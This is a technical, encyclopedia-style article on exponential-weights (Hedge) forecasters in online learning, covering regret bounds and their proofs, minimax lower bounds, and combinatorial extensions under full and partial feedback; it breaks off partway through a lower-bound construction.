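# Exponentially weighted average forecasters: worst-case regret against bounded losses, and when the method is not minimax-optimal

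## The prediction game, the forecaster and what regret measures

An exponentially weighted average forecaster is a rule for choosing repeatedly among the same actions without a model of their future losses. It keeps a running total of the loss each action would have brought so far and picks the next action at random, with probabilities that shrink exponentially as those totals grow. It belongs to online learning, a field between machine learning and game theory that studies step-by-step decisions on data that need not follow any statistical pattern. Other names for it are Hedge, multiplicative weights and exponential weights.

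Without a statistical model, there is no true distribution under which to judge a decision, so the field judges forecasters by their regret. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), a standard textbook, defines regret as the amount by which the forecaster's loss exceeds that of the best member, in hindsight, of a fixed reference group. The largest possible regret depends on which losses may occur and on how much the forecaster sees after each decision. In some games no method improves on the worst-case regret of exponential weights by more than a constant factor, while in others exponential weights is provably suboptimal.

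### N actions and one draw per round

The simplest game has N actions, often called experts because each was a source of advice in the original problem. A forecaster plays n rounds against an adversary. In round t, the forecaster chooses a probability distribution over the actions and draws one action from it. At the same time, the adversary assigns each action a loss between 0 and 1. The forecaster incurs the loss of the action it drew and then sees all N losses.

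"Simultaneously" here means that the adversary moves without knowing how the forecaster's current draw will come out. It may know the forecaster's algorithm and everything that happened in earlier rounds, so it can work out the current probabilities. A guarantee that holds against this adversary also holds for traffic, weather or prices, whatever produces them, so the adversary need not represent anyone hostile.

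A useful guarantee is possible only because the forecaster draws its action at random. If it did not randomise, the adversary could compute its next action, give that action loss 1 and give the rest loss 0. After n rounds the forecaster would have lost n. The N actions would also have lost n in total, so the best one would have lost at most n/N, and the gap would grow in proportion to n. *Importance weighting without importance weights* (2015) points out that no deterministic algorithm avoids this linear growth in the structured games described below either.

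Exponential weights sets its probabilities as follows. Write Lₜ₋₁(i) for the total loss of action i over the first t − 1 rounds. Then

pₜ(i) = exp(−η Lₜ₋₁(i)) / Σⱼ exp(−η Lₜ₋₁(j)),

where the sum runs over all N actions and η > 0 is the learning rate. In round 1 every total is zero, so all actions are equally likely. After each round the forecaster multiplies the weight of action i by exp(−η × its latest loss) and rescales the weights to sum to one. With η close to zero the choice stays nearly uniform for a long time. With a very large η the forecaster almost always follows the current leader, which makes it nearly as predictable as a deterministic one. Only differences between actions matter: a constant that enters every action's loss in a round cancels in the fraction.

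Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, studied a pool of algorithms that each predict a yes-or-no label. Their master algorithm takes a weighted vote and, when it errs, multiplies the weight of every pool member that was wrong by a fixed number β below 1. A randomised version picks one pool member with probability proportional to its weight and follows it. Vovk developed a related scheme, the aggregating algorithm, in the same period. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, then replaced mistakes with losses anywhere between 0 and 1 and named the result Hedge; their β is exp(−η). Their example is a gambler who splits each wager among several friends, so the probabilities are shares of money and the loss is a weighted average, which equals the expected loss of following one friend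 drawn at random with those probabilities.

### Three rounds on a small network

Suppose packets travel from P to Q through a network with seven one-way links: PA, PB, AC, AD, BD, CQ and DQ. The three routes are P–A–C–Q (upper), P–A–D–Q (middle) and P–B–D–Q (lower). The loss of a route is the sum of the delays on its links.

With η = ln 2, about 0.69, each unit of loss halves a weight. In each of three rounds, the adversary puts a delay of 1 on a single link and none on the others.

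| Round | Delayed link | Losses (upper, middle, lower) | Probabilities (upper, middle, lower) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA | 1, 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | DQ | 0, 1, 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | CQ | 1, 0, 0 | 2/5, 1/5, 2/5 | 2/5 |

After round 1 the weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Dividing by their sum, 2, gives the probabilities in the second row. Round 2 halves the weights of the middle and lower routes, leaving 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. Dividing by their sum, 5/4, gives the third row. The forecaster's expected loss over the three rounds is 109/60, about 1.82. The lower route loses 1 in total and the other two lose 2 each, so the regret is about 0.82.

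A uniform choice in every round would have lost slightly less on this sequence, 1.67. The weights help when one route keeps its advantage. If the upper and middle routes lost 1 in every round and the lower route lost 0, the uniform forecaster would lose 2/3 per round, while exponential weights with the same η would lose less than 2 in total, however long the game lasted.

### What the regret compares

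In symbols, the regret after n rounds is

E[total loss of the forecaster] − minᵢ E[total loss of action i].

The expectation covers the forecaster's random draws and any randomness on the adversary's side. The minimum is outside the expectation, so the forecaster is compared with the action that is best on average. A stricter definition puts the minimum inside and compares the forecaster with the action that turns out best in each run. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two actions loses 1. Every forecaster and each action then has an expected loss of n/2, so the regret is zero. But the better action in each run loses on average about √(n/(2π)) less than n/2, and this difference is the stricter regret. The two definitions agree whenever the adversary fixes all the losses before the game.

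When an adversary reacts to earlier draws, the regret formula uses the losses it actually chose, not those it would have chosen had the forecaster played one action throughout. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that a guarantee on expected loss against fixed sequences carries over to reactive adversaries if the forecaster computes its probabilities from past losses alone. Exponential weights meets this condition as long as it sees every loss. When it sees only some of them, its probabilities also depend on its past draws, and the argument no longer applies.

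### Actions as 0/1 vectors, and how much the forecaster sees

So far we have used the network only to generate three numbers per round. Its structure matters when there are many routes. For example, a chain of 20 stages with two parallel links at each stage has 2²⁰ routes, over a million, but the delays on its 40 links determine the loss of every route.

*Minimax Policies for Combinatorial Prediction Games* (Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2011) describes such problems with a set S of actions, each a vector of d zeros and ones. The adversary chooses a loss vector ℓ, also with d coordinates, and the loss of an action v is the inner product ℓ·v, the sum of the losses on the coordinates where v has a one. In the small network, d is 7. With the links in the order listed above, the upper route is (1,0,1,0,0,1,0), the middle one is (1,0,0,1,0,0,1) and the lower one is (0,1,0,0,1,0,1). Each has three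 ones, so m = 3. The game with N experts is the special case in which every action has a single one and d = N.

The same description fits many other choices. Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi (2013), in *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization*, mention m-sets, where the forecaster selects exactly m of d items. They also mention a website that fills m ranked places from M advertisements. Each pairing of a place with an advertisement is a coordinate, so d = m × M.

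Three versions of the game differ in what the forecaster learns after a round. Suppose the delays are 0.2 on PA, 0.5 on PB, 0.1 on AC, 0.4 on AD, 0.3 on BD, 0.6 on CQ and 0.1 on DQ, and the forecaster sent its packet by the middle route.

- Under full information it sees all seven delays and can work out that the other two routes would each have cost 0.9.
- Under semi-bandit feedback it sees the delays on the links it used: 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The first also tells it something about the upper route, which shares PA, and the last something about the lower route, which shares DQ.
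- Under bandit feedback it sees only the total, 0.7, with no indication of which link caused it.

If every action has a single entry equal to 1, semi-bandit and bandit feedback coincide, and the game is the classical multi-armed bandit. Under both types of partial feedback, the update formula requires losses that the forecaster has not observed, so the forecaster has to estimate them.

### Two limits on the adversary

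If the losses had no limit, the adversary could make the regret arbitrarily large by choosing larger losses. Audibert and colleagues consider two limits, both for non-negative losses.

An L-infinity adversary may choose any loss vector with coordinates between 0 and 1. On the small network, each link may have a delay of up to 1, so a route may have a total delay of up to 3. An L2 adversary may choose only loss vectors that give every action a total loss of at most 1. It could not put a delay of 1 on both PA and AC, because the upper route would then have a total delay of 2.

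The name "L-infinity" is apt, since the L-infinity norm of a vector is its largest coordinate in absolute value. The name "L2" is misleading because it suggests a limit on the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and there is no such limit. If AC, AD and BD each have a delay of 1, every route crosses exactly one of them and has a total delay of 1, so the L2 adversary may choose this vector even though its Euclidean norm is √3. If each link of the upper route has a delay of 1/√3 instead, the Euclidean norm is 1, but the route's total delay is √3, about 1.73, which exceeds the L2 limit.

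The limit on an L2 adversary depends on the action set S. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (Fan, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that permits negative losses and identifies the set of permitted loss vectors as the polar of the convex hull of S. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of actions, and the polar, as the paper uses the term, is the set of all vectors whose inner product with each of those averages lies between −1 and 1. Adding an action to S can therefore shrink the set of loss vectors available to an L2 adversary, but it leaves an L-infinity adversary's set unchanged.

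For non-negative losses, every L2 loss vector is also an L-infinity loss vector, provided that every coordinate appears in at least one action. Coordinates that appear in none never contribute to the loss and can be dropped. If an action v uses coordinate i, the loss on i is one of the non-negative terms that add up to the total loss of v. The L2 limit keeps this total at or below 1, so the loss on i is also at most 1.

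Conversely, an action's loss under an L-infinity loss vector is at most d, since an action has at most d ones. The vector meets the L2 limit once it is divided by d, so every L-infinity vector is d times some L2 vector. If all actions have m ones, a factor of m is enough, which on the small network is 3 rather than 7. When m = 1, the two classes are identical.

The first inclusion fails when losses can be negative. For example, a delay of 5 on PA and −5 on both AC and AD gives every route a total of zero, which satisfies the limit of Fan and colleagues even though the single coordinates are far outside [0,1]. In the plain game with N experts, the sign hardly matters. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026), for example, applies Hedge to rewards between −1 and 1. Converting each reward r into the loss (1 − r)/2 puts the losses in [0,1] and halves the regret.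 The width of the range does matter. In *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026), where rewards lie between 0 and B, the regret bound includes a factor of B.

Bounds on individual coordinates need more care. If each coordinate lies between α and β, subtracting α from every coordinate lowers an action's loss by α times its number of ones. When all actions have m ones, their losses fall by the same amount and the regret doesn't change. Dividing by β − α then completes the reduction to [0,1]. When actions have different numbers of ones, as with routes of different lengths, the subtraction can change which action is best.

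### Minimax regret for one action set and for the hardest

For a given action set, type of feedback and limit on the adversary, a forecaster's worst-case regret is the largest regret that any permitted adversary can inflict on it. The minimax regret of the game is the smallest worst-case regret over all forecasters. This definition ignores computing time, so a forecaster may count as optimal even if running it on a large network is infeasible.

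The minimax regret against L-infinity adversaries is at least that against L2 adversaries, because a larger class of losses can only help the adversary. It is also at most d times as large, or m times when all actions have m ones, because multiplying all losses by a constant multiplies the regret by the same constant. For the small network, the ratio of the two regrets is therefore between 1 and 3.

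The minimax regret is defined for a particular action set, and sets with the same d can have very different values. For example, with L2 adversaries and full information, a network of two separate routes with d/2 links each gives a two-expert game, whose minimax regret is of order √n regardless of the number of links. In a chain of k stages with two parallel links at each, d is 2k, and the adversary can spend n/k rounds on each stage in turn, playing a separate two-action game there. Each game forces a regret of order √(n/k), so the k games together force a regret of order √(kn).

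Audibert and colleagues study the hardest set. Their target is

Rₙ = max over S ⊆ {0,1}ᵈ of the minimax regret for S,

a single number for each d, n, type of feedback and limit on the losses. Their 2013 paper fixes m as well and takes the maximum over sets whose actions all have m ones, which gives a finer answer in terms of both m and d. Fan and colleagues instead ask whether exponential weights attains, for every given set, the minimax regret of that very set. The distinction is an old one: Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi already define one minimax regret for the worst class of N experts and another for a fixed class.

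The two standards are easy to confuse because "optimal" can refer to either. A forecaster whose regret on every set stays within a constant factor of Rₙ is optimal for the hardest set, but its regret on easy sets, such as the two separate routes, may be much larger than necessary. A forecaster that is optimal for each set separately is also optimal for the hardest. If the regret of exponential weights on some set S exceeds Rₙ by a growing factor, it exceeds the minimax regret of S by at least that factor, because Rₙ is the largest minimax regret of any set. But a proof that the method is not optimal for a given set does not settle whether its regret stays within a constant factor of Rₙ on every set.

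## N experts with full information: the basic bound and how tight it is

With N actions, losses between 0 and 1 and full information, exponential weights has regret at most √((n/2) ln N) after n rounds, provided that η suits n and N. The proof follows the total weight of all the actions,

Wₜ = Σᵢ exp(−η Lₜ(i)),

which starts at W₀ = N and shrinks as losses accumulate. When the forecaster's expected loss in a round is high, the total falls sharply. But it can never fall below the weight of the best action, and this limits how much the forecaster can lose.

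### The proof

Write L* for the total loss of the best action over n rounds and L̂ for the forecaster's expected total loss. The sum Wₙ is at least as large as its largest term, exp(−ηL*). Taking logarithms and subtracting ln W₀ = ln N gives

ln(Wₙ/W₀) ≥ −ηL* − ln N.

Now take a single round. The weight of action i shrinks by the factor exp(−η ℓₜ(i)), where ℓₜ(i) is its loss in round t. The total weight therefore shrinks by the average of these factors under the forecaster's current probabilities:

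Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁ = Σᵢ pₜ(i) exp(−η ℓₜ(i)) = E[exp(−ηX)],

where X is the loss of the action that the forecaster draws. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality of probability theory, covers any random X between 0 and 1:

ln E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ −η E[X] + η²/8.

Adding this up over all n rounds gives ln(Wₙ/W₀) ≤ −ηL̂ + η²n/8. Together with the lower limit on ln(Wₙ/W₀), and after division by η, the result is

L̂ − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηn/8.

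The term (ln N)/η comes from starting with equal weights, which the forecaster takes a long time to move to the best action when η is small. The term ηn/8 builds up over the rounds because the forecaster reacts to losses that may not continue. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / n), where it equals √((n/2) ln N). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give this proof for a more general game with convex losses.

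For n = 10,000 and N = 100, η is about 0.061. Each of the two terms in the bound is about 76, so the regret is at most 152, or 0.015 per round. Going from 100 experts to 10,000 doubles ln N but raises the bound only to 215. The bound is also fairly insensitive to η. With 100 experts, doubling or halving η from its ideal value raises the bound by a quarter, to 190.

The ideal η depends on n, which the forecaster may not know. The forecaster can guess a length and, whenever the game outlasts the guess, restart with a longer one and retune η. This "doubling trick" multiplies the bound by about 3.41. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi get a smaller bound by lowering the learning rate as the game goes on. With ηₜ = √(8 ln N / t) in round t, the regret after any number of rounds n is at most 2√((n/2) ln N) + √((ln N)/8), which is about 304 in the example.

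### The running cost is a variance

The η²/8 in Hoeffding's lemma comes from a variance. To see this, define

φ(s) = ln E[exp(−s(X − E[X]))].

Both φ and its first derivative are zero at s = 0. Its second derivative at s is the variance of the loss when the forecaster draws action i with probability proportional to pₜ(i) exp(−s ℓₜ(i)). By Taylor's theorem, φ(η) therefore equals (η²/2)Vₜ, where Vₜ is this variance at some s between 0 and η. At s = 0 the probabilities are those of the current round, and at s = η they are those of the next. When η is small the two hardly differ, so Vₜ is close to the variance of the loss under the forecaster's own distribution. Putting Vₜ in place of Hoeffding's constant gives

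L̂ − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) Σₜ Vₜ.

A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and if the variance is 1/4 in every round, the part of the bound that grows with n is again ηn/8. A version that computes the variance under exactly the current probabilities needs a slightly larger factor, (exp(η) − 1 − η)/η instead of η/2. The difference is 2% at η = 0.061.

The variance reaches 1/4 only if the forecaster puts half its probability on actions that lose 0 and half on actions that lose 1. If it puts 99% on an action that loses 0 and the rest on actions that lose 1, the variance is about 0.01, and the round contributes a twenty-fifth of what the basic bound allows for. A round in which all actions lose the same amount contributes nothing.

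A loss between 0 and 1 also has a variance no larger than its mean, because squaring such a number cannot increase it. The regret added each round should therefore be low when a good action exists and the forecaster has found it. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that if the forecaster knows the best action's total loss L* in advance and tunes η to it, its regret is at most √(2L* ln N) + ln N. With 100 actions and a best action that loses 100 in 10,000 rounds, this is about 35, compared with 152 from the basic bound. The distinction between range and variance matters more when structured actions can lose up to m in a round, because the variance of the forecaster's loss can then be as large as m²/4 but may be far smaller.

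### What no forecaster can avoid

For a lower bound, suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin for every action in every round, and the action loses 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Past losses carry no information about future ones, so every forecaster has an expected total loss of n/2, even one designed for this adversary. The best action in hindsight does better because it is the luckiest of N. Its total loss is n/2 minus half the maximum of N independent random walks with n steps of ±1.

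For large n, each walk divided by √n is close to a standard normal variable, and the expected maximum of N such variables approaches √(2 ln N) as N grows. The luckiest action is therefore ahead of the forecaster by about

½ · √n · √(2 ln N) = √((n/2) ln N),

which is the upper bound for exponential weights. This average is over random losses and uses the stricter regret. But if the average over loss sequences is this large, at least one fixed sequence does as much damage, and for fixed sequences the two definitions of regret agree.

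Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit the result to *How to Use Expert Advice*, a 1997 paper by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund, Haussler, Helmbold, Schapire and Warmuth. The result shows that no bound with a constant smaller than √(1/2) in front of √(n ln N) can hold for all n and N. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls such close agreement between upper and lower bounds "an extremely rare case" and describes Hedge as minimax optimal for this game.

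However, this agreement holds only in the limit, with n growing first and then N. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (Orabona and Pal, 2015) replaces the limit with an explicit inequality that holds whenever n ≥ 7 and N is between 2 and exp(n/3). The inequality has the right leading constant, but its correction terms are so large that at n = 10,000 and N = 100 it gives a negative number. It becomes informative only with tens of thousands of actions. The normal approximation is more useful here. The expected maximum of 100 standard normal variables is about 2.51, so coin flips force a regret of about 125. The best possible guarantee for this game is therefore between about 125 and 152.

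### Two actions

The gap is wider with few actions. For two actions, Thomas Cover found the exact minimax regret in 1965, and it approaches √(n/(2π)), about 0.40√n. The bound for exponential weights is √((n/2) ln 2), about 0.59√n.

*Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2014) gives a short derivation of Cover's value. It shows that an optimal adversary can always be "balanced", meaning that all actions have the same expected loss in each round. Every forecaster has the same expected loss against a balanced adversary, so the adversary only has to maximize the expected gap between the average total loss of the actions and that of the best action. With two actions, this gap is half the difference between their total losses. The difference grows fastest if exactly one action loses in each round and a fair coin decides which. The regret is then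 half the expected distance of a simple random walk from its start after n steps, which for large n is Cover's value. Two independent coins would force a regret of only 0.28√n, because both actions would have the same loss in about half of the rounds.

The optimal forecaster follows each action with the probability that it would finish ahead if the rest of the game were coin flips, which depends on the lead and the number of rounds left. Suppose one action leads by 10. The optimal forecaster follows the trailing action with probability 0.46 when 10,000 rounds remain, but with probability 0.16 when 100 remain. Exponential weights, tuned for a game of 10,000 rounds, uses only the lead, so it follows the trailing action with probability 0.44 in both cases. No learning rate η removes this difference, and Gravin and colleagues prove that even a random mixture of learning rates cannot reproduce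 the optimal forecaster.

This leaves open whether exponential weights can suffer regret of 0.59√n or the bound is loose. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that it can, using a deterministic adversary. The adversary makes the two actions lose alternately for most of the game, then makes the same action lose in each of the last n^(3/4) rounds.

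During the alternating phase, the two actions have equal total losses before every second round, and the forecaster follows each with probability 1/2. In the rounds between, one action is ahead by 1, and the forecaster puts slightly more probability on it just before it loses. Each pair of rounds adds 1/2 − 1/(exp(η) + 1) to the regret, or about η/4, so the whole phase adds about ηn/8. In the final phase, one action pulls ahead, and the forecaster shifts towards it too slowly. When the lead is k, the forecaster still puts probability 1/(exp(ηk) + 1) on the losing action, and these probabilities add up to about (ln 2)/η. The regret from the two phases therefore matches the two terms of the upper bound. For every η their sum is at least √((n/2) ln 2), up to lower-order terms, so the upper bound is exact as n grows. In a game of 10,000 rounds, exponential weights guarantee a regret of about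 59, against about 40 for the optimal forecaster.

### How fast the gap closes

The same adversary works for any even N. It splits the actions into two equal groups that lose in turn, and then makes every action but one lose. The regret is again √((n/2) ln N) for large n. For odd N the groups are unequal, and the lower bound is multiplied by √(1 − 1/N²), which is 0.94 for three actions and approaches 1 as N grows.

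We can therefore compare the worst-case regret of exponential weights with the regret an adversary can force on any forecaster. A good adversary picks half of the actions at random in each round and makes them lose. This forces √(N/(N − 1)) times as much regret as flipping an independent coin for each action, and for N = 2 it is Cover's adversary. The table gives both regrets for large n, as multiples of √n.

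| Actions N | Exponential weights, worst case | Any forecaster, at least | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.40 (exact) | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.81 | at most 1.32 |
| 100 | 1.52 | 1.26 | at most 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 1.62 | at most 1.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.63 | 2.43 | at most 1.08 |

The ratio approaches 1 slowly. Even with a million actions, these figures do not rule out a forecaster that improves on exponential weights by up to 8%. An improvement of that size hardly matters for most purposes, and it is small compared with the factors that grow with m or d in structured problems.

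Gravin and colleagues show in their 2016 paper that, for even N, lowering the learning rate η during the game does not improve the best achievable constant, even when n is known. Raising η towards the end looks more promising, since the optimal two-action forecaster also reacts more sharply as time runs out. For arbitrary schedules, including random ones, they prove a lower bound of two thirds of √((n/2) ln N), using an adversary that switches from alternation to the final phase at a random time. A refinement raises the fraction to 0.68. For two actions, this gives a bound of about 0.68 × 0.59 ≈ 0.40 times √n, which is practically the minimax value, so these lower bounds do not rule out that a well-chosen schedule closes nearly all of the gap in that case.

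### Games of random length, and three or more actions

Much of the work on exact values assumes that the game ends after each round with a fixed small probability δ, so that it lasts 1/δ rounds on average. The time left then has the same distribution at every stage, and the optimal forecaster depends only on the current totals. For two actions, it follows the trailing one with probability of about ½ exp(−√(2δ) k) when the lead is k. This is close to the form of exponential weights, and the regret of exponential weights exceeds the minimax regret by much less than in a game of known length. Gravin and colleagues (2016) find a regret of 0.391/√δ for the best fixed η, about 11% above the minimax value of 0.354/√δ.

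For three actions, the 2014 paper gives the optimal forecaster and a minimax regret of 0.471/√δ for small δ. Its analysis uses the fact that, against a balanced adversary, the expected gap between the leading action and the average grows only in rounds that start with a tie for the lead. The adversary should therefore bring the two leading actions level as often as possible. This suggested the "comb" adversary, which ranks the actions by their totals and tosses a coin to decide whether all the odd-ranked or all the even-ranked actions lose. Exactly one of the top two actions loses in each round, so the gap between them always changes. Gravin and colleagues conjectured that comb is optimal for any number of actions when δ is small or n is large.

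Comb is optimal for up to four actions. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang proved the four-action case, where the minimax regret is 0.555/√δ. For five actions, *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) solves the differential equation that describes the game for small δ and obtains a minimax regret of 0.613/√δ. The optimal adversary sets the first- and third-ranked actions against the other three. In this limit, comb's choice is optimal only when the top two actions are tied and the next two are also tied. This does not by itself refute the conjecture, which concerns a game that starts with all five actions tied, but Calder and Drenska announce a separate proof that comb is not optimal in that game either. *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping* (2026) uses probabilistic methods to construct a solution for five actions.

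Calder and Drenska (2026) prove in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* that, with six or more actions, no adversary whose choice depends only on the ranking is optimal in every position, whether the game has a random or a fixed length. An optimal adversary must also consider how far apart the actions are. Nobody has an explicit formula for the minimax regret, but the same paper determines how it behaves when N is large. It improves the older upper bound from exponential weights, √((ln N)/2)/√δ, by multiplying it by √π/2, about 0.89, and shows that the new bound is exact in the limit of large N. The factor arises from the random length of the game, because regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and the average of a square root is smaller than the square root of the average.

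### When the forecaster sees altered losses

All these guarantees assume that the forecaster sees the true losses. *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts* (Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In the paper's game, the adversary chooses true losses but shows the forecaster altered ones. For each action, the differences between true and shown losses add up to at most C over the game. One action has a true loss of zero in every round, so the forecaster's regret equals its total true loss.

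No forecaster can keep this loss below the order of C ln N. An adversary can force a loss of this order by dividing the game into about log₂ N stages of C rounds each. In each stage, a random half of the actions that have not yet lost begins to lose 1 in every round, but the adversary shows a loss of 0 for them until the stage ends. The forecaster cannot tell the two halves apart, so it loses at least 1/2 per round on average.

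Exponential weights matches this order with η = 1/C, which requires knowing C. With a constant rate such as η = 1, its regret on the true losses can be at least of order C²/ln N, which is far worse when C is large compared with (ln N)². Its regret on the shown losses stays small even then, but the adversary can steer the forecaster from one action to the next and, each time, hide true losses on the action that currently has most of the weight. Every action has its own allowance of C, so the hidden losses can add up to much more than C.

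Sima and colleagues prove that when C is unknown, no schedule that gradually adjusts η in response to the shown losses is good enough. For any exponent β between 1 and 3/2, there are games in which the forecaster's loss is at least of order C^β. When N grows polynomially with C, this exceeds C ln N by a factor that is a power of C. They get a much better bound with a modified forecaster that restarts. It tracks the smallest total among the shown losses, and each time this total has doubled, it resets all weights to 1 and lowers η accordingly. Its loss is at most of order C ln C ln N, which is within a factor of ln C of the optimum.

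They also ran the forecasters against the adversary from their proof, with β = 4/3, 16 to 4,096 actions and 20,000 rounds. The loss grew roughly as C^1.03 with restarts, C^1.07 when the forecaster was given C, and C^1.44 with a standard gradual schedule.

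## Treating every structured action as an expert: full-information bounds for both adversaries

The bound for N experts does not depend on what the experts are, so the simplest way to handle a structured action set S is to treat every action in it as a separate expert and run exponential weights over all of them. This method is called expanded exponential weights, or EXP2. The three rounds worked out earlier are an example of EXP2 on the small network, which has three experts. A chain of 20 stages with two parallel links each has 2²⁰ experts.

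In *Hedging Structured Concepts* (2010), Koolen, Warmuth and Kivinen call the method Expanded Hedge and see two problems with it. It has to maintain a weight for every action, and there may be exponentially many actions. Its regret bound also depends on the largest loss an action can have in one round. The first problem can often be solved. The second matters for only one of the two adversaries.

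### Running EXP2 without listing the actions

An action's loss is a sum over its coordinates, so its weight is a product over them. If L(i) is the total loss so far on coordinate i and b(i) = exp(−η L(i)), then the weight of an action v is the product of b(i) over the coordinates where v has a one. The d numbers b(1), …, b(d) therefore determine all the weights, however many actions there are. The forecaster still has to sum the weights and draw an action.

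In a network without cycles, the forecaster can sum the route weights and draw a route by working backwards from the destination. In the small network after two rounds, with η = ln 2 and one unit of delay so far on each of PA and DQ, b is 1/2 on those two links and 1 on the others. Let Z of a node be the total weight of all routes from that node to Q. Then Z(C) = 1 and Z(D) = 1/2. From A a packet can go to C or D, so Z(A) = 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, and from B it can go only to D, so Z(B) = 1/2. Therefore Z(P) = ½ · 3/2 + 1/2 = 5/4, the same sum as before. To draw a route, the forecaster leaves P by PA with probability (3/4)/(5/4) = 3/5 and continues from A to C with probability 1/(3/2) = 2/3. The upper route therefore has probability 2/5, as in the table for round 3. On the 20-stage chain, the same calculation takes 40 numbers instead of a million.

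Takimoto and Warmuth (2003), in *Path Kernels and Multiplicative Updates*, developed this technique. Each update multiplies the factors on the links, and a renormalisation step then makes the probabilities of leaving each node add up to one again. Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, extended it to any set of 0/1 vectors for which the sum

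K(b) = Σ over v in S of the product of b(i) over the coordinates i in v

is easy to compute. The probability that EXP2 uses coordinate i is 1 − K(b with b(i) set to zero)/K(b). For link PA in the example, this is 1 − (1/2)/(5/4) = 3/5. Computing K a total of d + 1 times therefore gives the probabilities of all d coordinates, and the expected loss depends on nothing else.

Whether K is easy to compute depends on S. For m-sets, dynamic programming works, and for spanning trees K is a determinant. For permutations K is the permanent of a matrix, which is believed to be hard to compute exactly, and Koolen and colleagues suggest approximating the distribution by random sampling. Farina and colleagues' main application is games such as poker, with sequential moves and hidden information. A strategy in such a game fixes a move for every situation a player may face, so the number of strategies is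 exponential in the size of the game tree. One round of EXP2 still takes time only linear in that size.

### Two upper bounds from one argument

The regret analysis carries over from N experts with |S| in place of N and a wider range of losses. In their 2011 paper, Audibert and colleagues use a version with the mean square of the loss in place of its variance. If Xₜ is the loss of the action that EXP2 draws in round t, then

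regret ≤ (ln |S|)/η + (η/2) Σₜ E[Xₜ²].

There are only 2ᵈ vectors of d zeros and ones, so ln |S| is at most d ln 2. An L2 adversary keeps Xₜ at or below 1, while an L-infinity adversary can raise it to d. The two bounds are therefore

- against L2 adversaries, (d ln 2)/η + ηn/2, which equals √(2dn ln 2) at η = √(2d ln 2 / n);
- against L-infinity adversaries, (d ln 2)/η + ηnd²/2, which equals √(2d³n ln 2) at η = √(2 ln 2 / (dn)).

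Hoeffding's lemma would halve both bounds. The second bound is exactly d times the first, and its learning rate is d times smaller, because it comes from dividing all losses by d, applying the first bound, and multiplying the resulting regret by d.

The L2 bound depends on S only through its size. *The Price of Bandit Information for Online Optimization* (Dani, Hayes and Kakade, 2008) contains this observation, from a time when other bounds still depended on the diameters of the decision and loss sets. Dani, Hayes and Kakade also allow infinite decision sets, which they replace with at most (4dn)^(d/2) representative points, adding √(dn) to the loss. The replacement also adds a logarithmic factor to the bound, which doesn't appear for sets of 0/1 vectors.

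For some sets, ln |S| can be well below d ln 2. In the games studied by Farina and colleagues, it is at most M ln A, where M is the largest number of ones in a strategy vector and A is the largest number of moves available at any decision. With payoffs between 0 and 1, EXP2's regret is then of order √(Mn ln A). Treating each strategy as an expert therefore improved on earlier methods designed for these games, whose best bound with linear time per round was of order M√(n ln A).

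If every action has m ones, S has at most (ed/m)ᵐ members, and an L-infinity adversary can make an action lose at most m. The bound is then of order

m · √(n · m log(d/m)) = m^(3/2) √(n log(d/m)),

as Audibert and colleagues note in their 2013 paper. (For m close to d, one should read log(d/m) as 1 + log(d/m).) When m is a fixed fraction of d, this is again of order d^(3/2)√n.

For the chain of 20 stages with n = 10,000, the sharper constants from Hoeffding's lemma show that the regret of EXP2 is at most 263 against an L2 adversary. Against an L-infinity adversary, the bound is about 5,270, because a route can lose up to 20 in a round.

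### What an adversary can force on any forecaster

For the lower bound against L-infinity adversaries, Audibert and colleagues group the coordinates into d/2 pairs and let S contain every vector with exactly one 1 in each pair. This is the chain with d/2 stages. Since the adversary may set each delay separately, it can play d/2 independent two-expert games at once. It can force a regret of order √n in each game, and these regrets add up to order d√n.

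In long games, each two-expert game has Cover's value of about 0.40√n, so the total is about 0.20 d√n. Audibert and colleagues state a much smaller constant, 0.008, but their bound holds whenever n ≥ d. If all actions have m ones, running m games in parallel, each with d/m experts, gives a lower bound of order m√(n log(d/m)).

An L2 adversary cannot play all these games at once, because a route that took the slow link at every stage would lose d/2. The construction for this case instead draws one of the d coordinates at random in each round and sets the loss on all the others to zero, so no action can lose more than 1. The adversary secretly chooses which coordinate in each pair is better. When drawn, the better coordinate has loss 1 with probability 1/2, and the worse one has loss 1 with probability 1/2 + ε.

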